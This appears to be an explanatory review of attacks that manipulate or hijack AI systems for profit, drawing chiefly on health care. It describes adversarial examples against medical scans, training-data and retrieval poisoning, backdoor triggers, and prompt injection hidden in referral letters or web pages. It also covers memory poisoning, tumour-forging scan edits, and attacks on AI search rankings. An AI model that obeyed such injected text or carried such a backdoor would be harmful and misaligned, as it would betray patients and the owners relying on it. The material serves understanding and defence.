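# Manipulating and Hijacking AI Systems for Profit: Attacks, Evidence and Defences in Health Care and Other Sectors

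## What it means to mislead or take over an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read medical scans, draft letters, rank products, screen job applications and check insurance claims. Money often depends on their output, which gives some people a reason to interfere with them. Manipulation means giving an AI system inputs or data chosen to produce an answer that benefits the person who supplied them. For example, a patient might alter a scan so that software reports an injury. Hijacking means taking over a system's instructions, memory, account or software so that it works for someone other than its owner or user. An assistant has been hijacked if a command hidden in an email makes it forward its owner's messages to a stranger.

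Most research on such attacks belongs to a field called adversarial machine learning. In machine learning, the method behind nearly all present AI, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current final edition of a taxonomy of the attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines the field by attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, with comments due by 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on AI systems that take actions and indexes those attacks separately. It also uses the term "super intelligence (SI)" where earlier editions used "AI".

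### A hospital system and its parts

A hospital might buy software for its chest clinic that checks X-rays for pneumonia, drafts notes for patients' records, and proposes billing codes. The hospital sends these codes to insurers to show what it wants payment for, and insurers usually pay more for a severe diagnosis than for a mild one.

The part that reads the X-ray is a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories. An input is whatever the system receives for a task, here a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each point in the image. The classifier computes a score for "pneumonia" and a score for "no pneumonia", and reports the category with the higher score. It learned to do this from examples rather than from rules written by engineers. The vendor collected thousands of X-rays that radiologists had already labelled, known as the training data,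 and an automatic procedure adjusted the classifier's internal numbers, its parameters, until the scores matched the labels as closely as possible. Vassilev and colleagues divide the life of a model into a training stage and a deployment stage, when it works on live inputs. Different people can reach the model at each stage.

A language model drafts the note. This program has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, so it can summarise, answer questions and follow written instructions. The text it receives is its prompt. In the hospital, the prompt begins with the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), which might require a certain layout and forbid invented findings. The software then adds the classifier's result, the family doctor's referral letter, and passages it has looked up in the hospital's drug guide and coding manual. Engineers call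 this lookup step retrieval-augmented generation. It lets the hospital change what the model draws on without retraining it.

The hospital does its billing with an agent, an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser, email, a payment service or a patient record. The agent's software runs in a loop. It prompts a language model, uses the output to choose and run a tool, and puts the tool's result into the next prompt. The hospital's agent opens the record, files the note, enters the code and, once a clerk approves, sends the claim. It also has a memory, which keeps facts and preferences from one session to the next. When the same software shows a doctor alerts or recommendations during treatment, this is called clinical decision support.

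### Where an attacker can act

The first way to mislead the classifier is to alter the X-ray file before the classifier receives it. The altered file can be an adversarial example, which is an input deliberately changed slightly to make a model misjudge it, often in a way no person would notice. For example, an attacker might make many pixels slightly lighter or darker so that the classifier scores "pneumonia" above "no pneumonia", while a radiologist still sees a healthy chest. Vassilev and colleagues call this an evasion attack. Their definition also includes visible changes and physical objects, such as printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition. Submitting another patient's X-ray, by contrast, is ordinary fraud that would also fool the radiologist.

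An attacker can also start much earlier by planting false or rigged material in the data a model learns from or looks things up in, which is called data poisoning. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, point out that a poisoner in medical imaging needs access only to the supply of training data, not to the deployed system. In the example, the poisoner could be anyone who contributes X-rays to a public collection that the vendor uses for training. The crudest method is to label healthy lungs as "pneumonia". If radiologists do the labelling, the attacker has to leave the labels correct and tamper only with the images, which researchers call clean-label poisoning. The vendor's routine accuracy checks will usually reveal poisoning that makes a model less accurate overall, but poisoning that changes the answer for a few chosen cases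 is much harder to detect.

Attackers can also poison the reference material that an AI system consults. A false entry in the drug guide can put one company's product at the top of every note on pneumonia without changing the language model. In NIST's glossary, "data poisoning" refers only to attacks on training data, and Vassilev and colleagues discuss rigged reference material under prompt injection. Using "data poisoning" for both training data and reference material is more convenient in medicine, where the doctor receives the same bad advice either way.

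A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an attacker might add a small white square to the corner of some training X-rays and label all of them "pneumonia". The classifier learns to associate the square with the diagnosis. It still judges ordinary scans correctly, so it passes the hospital's acceptance tests, but it reports pneumonia whenever the square appears. The attacker has to tamper with both the training data and the later scan. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require both steps. The trigger must also be rare in normal use, or it would activate the behaviour by accident and reveal the backdoor.

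Language models have a weakness of their own because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. For example, the vendor's rules and a referral letter arrive as a single run of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction although it came from someone with no right to instruct it. In the direct form, the user types this text. A billing clerk, for instance, might tell the system to disregard the vendor's rules and choose the more expensive billing code. A jailbreak is a related attack in which the user tries to get past restrictions on what a model may produce.

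Indirect prompt injection hides the text in a web page, document, image or email that the model reads while doing its task. The referral letter could carry a line in white type on a white background, which the doctor would not see but the model would read. Here the attacker is a third party who never touches the hospital's software, and the user is often the victim. The attack becomes memory poisoning if the line plants an instruction or false fact in the agent's stored memory so that it affects later conversations. Deleting the letter does not remove a false fact that has been saved, and that fact can turn up in other patients' notes.

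Some attackers take over an AI system without tricking the model. A thief with a stolen password or access key can log in to a hospital's AI account, read any data the account can reach and run his own work at the hospital's expense. Others attack through the supply chain by putting malicious code in a model, plug-in or code library that the vendor took from another firm. The code then reaches every customer who installs it. Vassilev and colleagues observe that AI inherits the weak points of ordinary software supply chains and adds new ones, such as collected data and third-party models. They leave attacks on the underlying computers to conventional cybersecurity. Such attacks still count as hijacking, because the hospital has lost control of its AI system.

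Lastly, an owner can rig its own system for a paying third party. The health-records company Practice Fusion, for example, took money from a drug maker and set its prescribing alerts to favour the maker's drug. A doctor who trusts such an alert is misled, even though nobody has broken in or tampered with an input. The index of attacks in the 2025 NIST edition has no entry for this. The nearest term, "integrity violation", means forcing a system to misperform against its intended objectives, which does not fit here because the owner chose the objective.

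### The limits of the subject

Manipulation and hijacking overlap. A hidden line of text that makes a model praise one drug in a clinical note is hijacking, because it overrides the model's instructions, but the attacker gains only a slanted answer, which is the usual aim of manipulation. If the hidden line instead made an agent send the patient's record to an outside address, the attacker would be using the hospital's own access. A second opinion may be enough to protect against a slanted answer, but a system that can take actions for an attacker needs limits on what it can do.

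Using AI as a tool to attack someone else is a separate subject. A criminal who has a chatbot write fraudulent emails, or who generates a fake voice to deceive a bank clerk, has not misled or taken over the AI system, because it did what its user wanted. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) likewise separates cybersecurity attacks on AI systems from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Ordinary mistakes, such as a classifier missing a faint pneumonia on an unaltered scan, are not attacks either.

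### Threat models and success rates

Whether a system is vulnerable depends on the threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into four groups: integrity violations, which make the output serve the attacker; privacy compromises, which expose restricted information; availability breakdowns, which stop others from using the system; and misuse enablement, which removes the owner's restrictions. People who attack for profit mostly want a false output or somebody's data.

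Attackers' knowledge of a model ranges from white-box, where they know everything about it, including its parameters, to black-box, where they can at most send queries and read the answers. Researchers study white-box attacks because they show the worst that could happen, but black-box attacks are more practical. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat, and a defence that has faced only older, standard attacks has not had a serious test. Attackers may be able to change the training data, the live input, the documents that a model looks up, the parameters or the source code.

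Two possible attackers of the imaginary hospital's classifier show how widely threat models can differ. A patient who wants a disability payment knows nothing about the classifier, but he can bring in a disc of scans from another clinic. An engineer at the vendor knows the model completely and can alter its training, though she may never handle a patient's file. Checking every outside disc for tampering would hinder the patient but wouldn't stop the engineer from altering the training.

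The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted. If an experimenter alters 100 X-rays of healthy lungs and the classifier reports pneumonia on 80 of them, the rate is 80 per cent. Some of those 80 may be scans that the classifier misjudged before they were altered, and a careful experimenter leaves these out. If an attack has a 10 per cent success rate, an attacker who tries it 20 times has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once, provided the tries are independent and nobody reacts to the failures.

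The rate also assumes that the attack reaches its target. Outside the laboratory, the chance that one planted attack pays off is roughly a product:

chance that the system takes in the material × attack success rate × chance that nobody catches the result

With invented probabilities of 1 per cent, 90 per cent and 50 per cent, an attack that would look nearly unstoppable in an experiment has an overall chance of success of 0.45 per cent, less than one in 200. An attacker who can plant thousands of copies cheaply may still find those odds worthwhile.

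### Who profits

The table lists the people who stand to gain, with examples from health care where possible. One entry, generative engine optimisation, means rewriting one's own web content so that AI search and shopping assistants show or recommend it more. Much of it is ordinary marketing, but it gradually turns into manipulation as the content becomes false or carries hidden instructions.

| Who | What they want | Attacks that fit |
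|---|---|---|
| Seller of a drug, device or consumer product | More prescriptions or purchases | Generative engine optimisation; poisoned reference material; indirect prompt injection in web pages; paying an owner to rig the system |
| Claimant, such as a patient or benefit applicant | A payment or an approval | Adversarial example in a scan, photograph or form; hidden text in a supporting document |
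| Provider, such as a hospital or clinic | A higher billing code, or fewer refused claims | Adversarial example or altered note sent to the insurer's software; direct prompt injection in its own |
| Vendor of the AI system | Sales, or a fee from a third party | Rigged recommendations; a backdoor in the product |
| Thief | Patient records, passwords, money or computing power | Indirect prompt injection against an agent; memory poisoning; stolen accounts; malicious code in the supply chain |

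The same party can be both attacker and victim. A hospital that alters its scans to get claims past an insurer's classifier may itself run an AI agent that a thief can hijack through a referral letter. Some attacks take little skill. Vassilev and colleagues describe people who wore masks or held up pictures of others in front of an identity-checking service to collect unemployment benefits fraudulently.

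Several kinds of evidence help show how serious these attacks are. Theory can explain why an attack is possible and when it would be profitable, but not how often anyone tries it. Laboratory experiments measure how often attacks succeed under chosen conditions, which may include access that a real attacker lacks. Measurements of the live web count the content that people have planted to influence AI systems, but usually cannot show whether it worked. Case reports show that a particular attack or fraud happened, but leave out those that nobody detected. Trials with people show whether a doctor or shopper notices a manipulated answer or acts on it.

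## Theory: why trained models can be fooled and who gains from it

An attack on an AI system requires a weakness in the system and a person who gains by exploiting it. Mathematics and computer science explain where the weaknesses come from, and economics helps explain when they are worth exploiting.

### Small changes add up

The simplest kind of image classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results. In symbols the score is w·x, where x is the list of pixel values and w the list of weights. Suppose the classifier reports pneumonia whenever the score is above zero, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount e. His best plan is to brighten every pixel that has a positive weight and darken every pixel that has a negative one. Each change then pushes the score upwards, and the total is

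largest shift = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where the bars mean the size of a weight without its minus sign.

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If the weights have an average size of 0.001 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 2/255 (two brightness steps in an ordinary image file) in the direction that raises the score adds 50,176 × 0.001 × 2/255, or about 0.39. A scan of a healthy chest that scored −0.20 now scores +0.19, and the classifier reports pneumonia. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. If all the weights are the same size, it typically moves the score by about 0.002. A classifier can therefore handle grainy scans well and still be fooled by a deliberate change that is no larger.

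Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6 per cent on ordinary images to 99 per cent on altered ones, though the alterations could be as large as a quarter of the full brightness range. People can see changes of that size but can still read the digits easily.

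Modern classifiers are deep networks, which pass the image through many layers and have no single weight for each pixel. An attacker can use the gradient instead, a list of numbers showing how fast the model's error would grow if each pixel became slightly brighter. Engineers compute gradients all the time in order to train a network. They hold the image fixed and adjust the parameters to reduce the error, whereas the attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase it. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

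x′ = x + e · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error, θ the parameters, y the correct label, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each change.

A gradient is accurate only close to the image at which it was computed, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π means that any pixel changed by more than e is pulled back to within e of its original value. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits the method to Madry and colleagues and calls it the standard attack for testing defences. Both formulas require the model's parameters. An attacker who lacks them can build a similar model, attack that, and try the altered image on the target. This often works, because models with different designs and training data tend to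 misclassify the same altered images.

The linear explanation is less certain for deep networks than the attacks' success suggests. If it were right, an image and its altered version would lie in the same linear region, a set of inputs for which the network's output is a weighted sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the two lie in different regions, and that the output bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one.

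One explanation for adversarial examples is that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but are invisible to people and destroyed by small changes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues instead that the set of images a network places in one category extends in far too many independent directions. Another explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and a change aimed at one disturbs others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable, but that models can be vulnerable without it. In August 2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still described the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research.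 The dispute matters most to engineers who hope to remove the cause, because an attacker needs only a gradient that works.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Attacking a language model may take no mathematics. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection. They argued that a model which looks things up blurs the line between data and instructions, so letting it read a stranger's web page resembles running a stranger's program. They also noted that prompt injection takes less skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model.

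Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, although security engineers often compare the two. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the difference. A programmer can stop SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database cannot run the text as a command. A language model receives both instructions and data in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own on their behalf.

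Developers put labels around each stretch of text to show whether it came from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether these labels have the intended effect inside the model. The researchers placed identical web text inside different labels and trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise each label from the model's internal numbers. They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. Passages in the style of the model's reasoning received an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning. The figure was still 85 per cent when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, so style outweighed the label. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success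 rate rose from 2 per cent where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70 per cent where they measured the most. This is good evidence for the one-stream argument, because the researchers took the probe readings before the model produced any output.

Whether the flaw is permanent is harder to say. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that no model can guarantee perfect resistance if it processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way throughout. Part of it concerns how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart from the model's internal numbers. When both are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

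½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical patterns of numbers and 1 if the patterns never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even a perfect detector would be wrong 5 per cent of the time. For single words the overlap is certain, because a word such as "write" enters the model as the same numbers whether it stands in an instruction or in a letter. For the deeper layers, where context has changed those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap and do not prove it. Their result also leaves out systems in which separate software decides which tools the model may use.

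Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, tried to remove the overlap between instructions and data. They applied a fixed rotation to the numbers that represent each word of data, so that "write" in a letter has different numbers from "write" in an instruction. Averaged over several models, the attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one set of injected texts and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another. They did not train the models on examples of attacks, so a developer who did might get better results. Still, a model can fail to act on the distinction even when data is reliably marked.

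*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that no filter that rewrites prompts before they reach a model can treat similar prompts similarly, leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every output safe. A filter that meets the first two conditions must leave at least one prompt on the borderline between safe and unsafe unchanged. The theorem does not apply to filters that refuse suspicious text instead of rewriting it, but these also refuse some honest requests. Proofs of this kind rule out a perfect defence, but a system could still resist nearly every attempt.

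### People adapt to a known rule

People can also beat a decision rule without tampering with it, by learning what it rewards and supplying it. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books, and the number then stops being a useful predictor.

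They describe the situation as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A player called Contestant sees the rule and may alter his input, at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so he alters the input only if that costs less than 2. Jury wants to judge Contestant correctly as he was before he altered anything.

The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical insurer that pays $1,000 to claimants with at least ten physiotherapy visits on record, which it takes as a sign of serious injury. Each extra visit costs a claimant $150 in fees and time. Someone with six visits needs four more, so they spend $600 and gain $400 overall. Someone with three would have to spend $1,050, so they don't bother. The insurer meant to pay people with ten visits but ends up paying everyone who started with four or more.

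The insurer could raise the requirement to sixteen visits. A claimant who started with ten visits would then find it worth spending $900 on six more, while one who started with nine would not spend $1,050 on seven. The insurer would again pay the people it meant to pay, but many of them would first have to buy treatment they don't need. Hardt and colleagues prove that a rule close to the best possible can be computed efficiently when costs have a simple form, as they do here. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means no fast method is known and few computer scientists expect one.

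Relying on facts that are hard to fake also helps. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers could easily change a review's length but would be reluctant to remove a link, since spam without its link loses its purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers adapted only a little. The reviews were real, but the researchers calculated the spammers' reactions instead of observing them.

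Keeping the rule secret is weaker protection than it seems, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from who gets accepted. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) extends the game to people who must estimate the rule this way. Adversarial examples fit this approach poorly. A program can alter 50,176 pixels with almost no effort, so an insurer that accepts image files from claimants cannot count on the files being hard to change.

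### Who gains from the error

Many AI systems have no opponent. When a radiologist runs software on her own patient's scan, she and the hospital that bought it both want the right answer. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that insurance claims are different. American hospitals and doctors want to be paid as much as possible, while insurers want to pay as little as possible and increasingly use machine learning to check claims. The provider writes the record and chooses the codes that the insurer's software reads, so it can profit when the software makes an error in its favour.

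Providers were already shaping claims in this way before anyone worried about adversarial examples. Some practise upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate of $250 billion for medical fraud as a whole. Other adjustments are harder to condemn because every code on the claim can be true. For example, the website of the Endocrine Society, a body of hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It suggested listing the diseases that make up the syndrome instead, such as high blood pressure.

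Finlayson and colleagues expected similar motives to appear wherever software made a decision worth money. A drug company could alter post-treatment scans if a regulator accepted an algorithm's reading of them as proof that a drug worked. A doctor might add phrases to a record so that a patient in real pain got past an insurer's opioid risk score.

A simple formula helps to show when an attempt is worthwhile:

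expected profit = p × G − c − q × L

Here p is the chance of success, G the gain, c the cost of the attempt, q the chance of getting caught, and L the resulting loss. Suppose an insurer pays $500 for removing a mole if its classifier reports cancer, and a clinic wants that payment for removing a harmless mole. The clinic can send a photograph of another patient's cancer or alter the photograph of the harmless mole. The software for altering photographs costs $50,000, or $100 a claim over 500 claims, and getting caught costs $20,000. All these figures are invented.

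| Method | p | c | q | Expected profit per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient's photograph, insurer makes no identity check | 0.95 | $5 | 0.01 | $270 |
| Another patient's photograph, insurer checks identity | 0.85 | $5 | 0.10 | −$1,580 |
| Altered photograph of the right patient | 0.70 | $100 | 0.005 | $150 |

The clinic does better with the crude method, submitting other patients' images, until the insurer starts to check whose mole each image shows. Finlayson and colleagues predicted that fraudsters would begin this way and turn to invisible alterations only once audits caught them. With only 50 claims, the software would cost $1,000 per claim and the clinic would lose money, so the technical attack suits large operators, or small ones who can buy it ready-made.

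Sceptics can also doubt that many fraudsters will ever need the technical attack. In one case described in *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020*, a review of published cases, a provider needed no software to bill a visit before a planned vasectomy at the highest level of complexity, although the record did not contain even a blood pressure reading. Finlayson largely agrees. In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), he answered "Nowhere close!" when asked whether such attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in health care. His team had fooled three medical classifiers in experiments, but he called the imaging attacks hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers to approve anything. He did find providers guessing at combinations of billing codes and keeping those that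 worked.

His one reply to the sceptics was about conscience. A doctor who would never send in another patient's scan might be comfortable rotating an image, or picking the most persuasive of the many taken at one appointment. The table leaves out this moral reluctance to commit outright fraud, and a subtle change may be the only method such a doctor would consider.

### The prisoner's dilemma in AI search

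Attacking AI search is cheap because a seller only has to add text to a web page he already owns. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, put invented cameras on web pages and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between them and well-known brands. When the pages contained hidden instructions, the invented cameras' recommendation rate rose from 34.0 to 59.4 per cent, about level with that of the real ones.

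They then let several sellers attack at once. With four competing products, a seller gained by attacking regardless of how many rivals were already doing so, but when all four attacked, each got fewer recommendations than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by acting selfishly but all of them lose when everyone does. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, often refused to recommend anything when several sellers attacked. The queries mostly named the researchers' own website, so the experiment left out the work of getting a page into the search results.

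Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, turned the dilemma into a formal model with two sellers who share a market worth 1. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p, in which case the attacker takes the whole market. If both attacks succeed, the sellers split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value, because shoppers get worse answers. With p = 0.8, c = 0.05 and β = 0.4, chosen here for illustration, a seller can expect these profits:

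| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller holds back | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Seller attacks | 0.85 | 0.26 |

Attacking pays better in both columns, so in a single round both sellers attack and get 0.26 instead of 0.50. Restraint can survive if they meet again and again, and each knows that one attack will end the truce for good. The condition is that a seller values the next period's profit at no less than a certain share of the present one's:

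(0.85 − 0.50) / (0.85 − 0.26) ≈ 0.59

A firm that expects to be in business for years may well pass this test. A fly-by-night seller won't.

Hu also found that making attacks less reliable can backfire. If a defence cuts the success rate in this example from 0.8 to 0.5, the required share rises from 0.59 to about 0.62. Weaker attacks do less damage to the market when everybody uses them, so the threat of retaliation deters sellers less. Making attacks more expensive always helps in the model, but they are cheap to begin with, and Hu cites experiments that cost roughly $15 to $450 to run. The model also assumes that each seller can see whether the other has attacked. Real sellers see only rankings and traffic, which makes a truce harder to keep.

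The clinic's choice in the mole example depends on how many photographs the insurer checks, and the sellers' choice depends on how long they expect to stay in business. Theory takes such numbers as given, so it cannot show how often people carry out these attacks. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated attack in health care, despite the motives they had listed.

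## Laboratory experiments on medical images and training data

### Faint changes to medical images

Finlayson's warnings about insurance fraud rested partly on experiments that tested whether attacks developed on everyday photographs would also work on medical images. For *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three classifiers from public data. One was designed to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, another a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the third melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in close-up photographs of moles. All three started from ResNet-50, a network already trained on everyday photographs, which the researchers trained further on medical images. Nearly all the successful medical classifiers of the time were built in a similar way.

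The team tried two attacks. The first, projected gradient descent run for 20 steps, made a faint change across the whole image. The second added an adversarial patch, a conspicuous pattern computed to push the classifier towards the attacker's chosen answer on any image. The researchers computed the attacks using the classifier's own parameters in the white-box tests and a separately trained network of the same design in the black-box tests. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier still labelled correctly.

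| Alteration | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Faint change, white-box | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Faint change, black-box | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Patch made from a real medical image | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

In the control, shown in the last row, covering part of the picture with a real image of the opposite diagnosis did far less damage than a computed patch. The classifiers also made their mistakes with high confidence. Their average confidence was 100 per cent under the white-box faint change, so a hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would have missed the errors.

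The black-box attacker still knew the network's design. Finlayson and colleagues thought this realistic because medical developers relied on a handful of standard designs and would probably publish their choice for transparency. They judged the faint changes invisible from their own viewing of the images, and did not test whether radiologists or other specialists could see them.

Other groups soon reported similar results. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) reviews earlier successful attacks on eye photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, with and without access to the model. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) adds attacks on ultrasound and endoscopy images, and on software that outlines an organ or tumour instead of naming a disease. At least ten of the attacks it lists assume full access to the model.

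The weakness persists in newer systems, at least in the part that compares images. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked three image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers so that software can find similar ones. They used projected gradient descent, the same method as in 2018, and changed each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness steps. The altered X-rays and tissue images came up in searches where they did not belong. Attackers without the encoder's parameters did about as well as those who had them, by making many small trial changes and measuring the effect of each. The study tested image search, so it does not show how often a faint change would reverse a current classifier's diagnosis.

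### Adding and removing tumours

If both a doctor and software read a scan, an alteration has to fool both. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) set out to do this in *CT-GAN*. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images, another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Their program cut a small cube out of a three-dimensional chest scan, blanked its centre, and filled the gap with either a tumour or healthy tissue. It then added noise to match the rest of the scan and put the cube back. The training data came from a free public collection of 888 lung scans, and each of the program's two versions took 26 hours to train on one graphics card.

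Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing what the experiment was about. Thirty scans had been edited to add tumours, 30 had been edited to remove them, and 20 were untouched. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of their 90 readings of the scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of their 90 readings of the scans with removed tumours. They made only one mistake in 60 readings of the untouched scans, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. A cancer-detection program that had won a $1 million competition in 2017 reported cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 scans with removed tumours.

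Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. According to the paper's introduction, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60 per cent of the added tumours and 87 per cent of the removed ones, but the results section gives success rates of 70 and 90 per cent. Neither pair of figures is precise, because the round included only five scans of each kind. Both pairs suggest that a warning helps more against added tumours, perhaps because a removed tumour leaves nothing to examine. In a cruder forgery, a program simply pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans, and one of the radiologists recognised all ten as fakes.

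A more robust classifier would not help against this attack, because the altered scan does show a tumour. A second radiologist reading the same file would probably make the same mistake. A new scan or a trustworthy copy of the original could reveal the fraud.

### Who could alter a scan, and would it pay?

Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an intruder could access the scans. With a hospital's permission, they waited one night for cleaners to open the doors, then hid a small computer between a CT scanner and the hospital network. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could then control it from the waiting room. They scanned a medical dummy and found that its images crossed the network unencrypted. The supplier of the hospital's imaging software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that encrypting this traffic was not common practice. The test covered one hospital in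 2019, but the break-in required no special knowledge of AI.

Strangers have few ways to profit from another person's diagnosis. Mirsky and colleagues suggest extortion, in which an attacker alters a few scans and demands money to reveal which ones. Patients and clinics have the most to gain, and they usually already have the scan. In another of the paper's scenarios, a patient buys disability insurance, fakes a car accident and adds a small brain haemorrhage or spinal fracture to the scan. The forgery would cost little because the researchers published their code, but the insurer could order a new scan.

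Faint changes to an image are profitable only where software makes the decision or overrules the doctor. Finlayson found no insurer or regulator using image classifiers in this way in 2019. If one did, a clinic could reduce its risk by altering only borderline images, on which specialists already disagree. Insurers could cheat too. Finlayson and colleagues point out that if the rules obliged an insurer to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier found advanced disease, the insurer could add noise to mildly positive images and pay for fewer operations.

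### False text in training data

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues tested how little false training text it takes to corrupt a medical language model. They simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre whose researchers took part, identifies the dataset as the Pile and reports that replacing as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data, one part in 100,000, significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The usual open-source benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, failed to reveal the poisoned models.

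The team's remedy checks a model's answers instead of its training. It compares the medical statements in them with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The technology journalist Halfacree quotes the researchers' finding that this caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content (*Don't Trust Doctor LLM*). About one harmful item in twelve would still get through, and the method depends on the database being complete and current.

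Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows, so giving the amount as a percentage can mislead. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random words, to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

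At every size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model the poison amounted to

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 per cent. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The number of documents also mattered most in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor.

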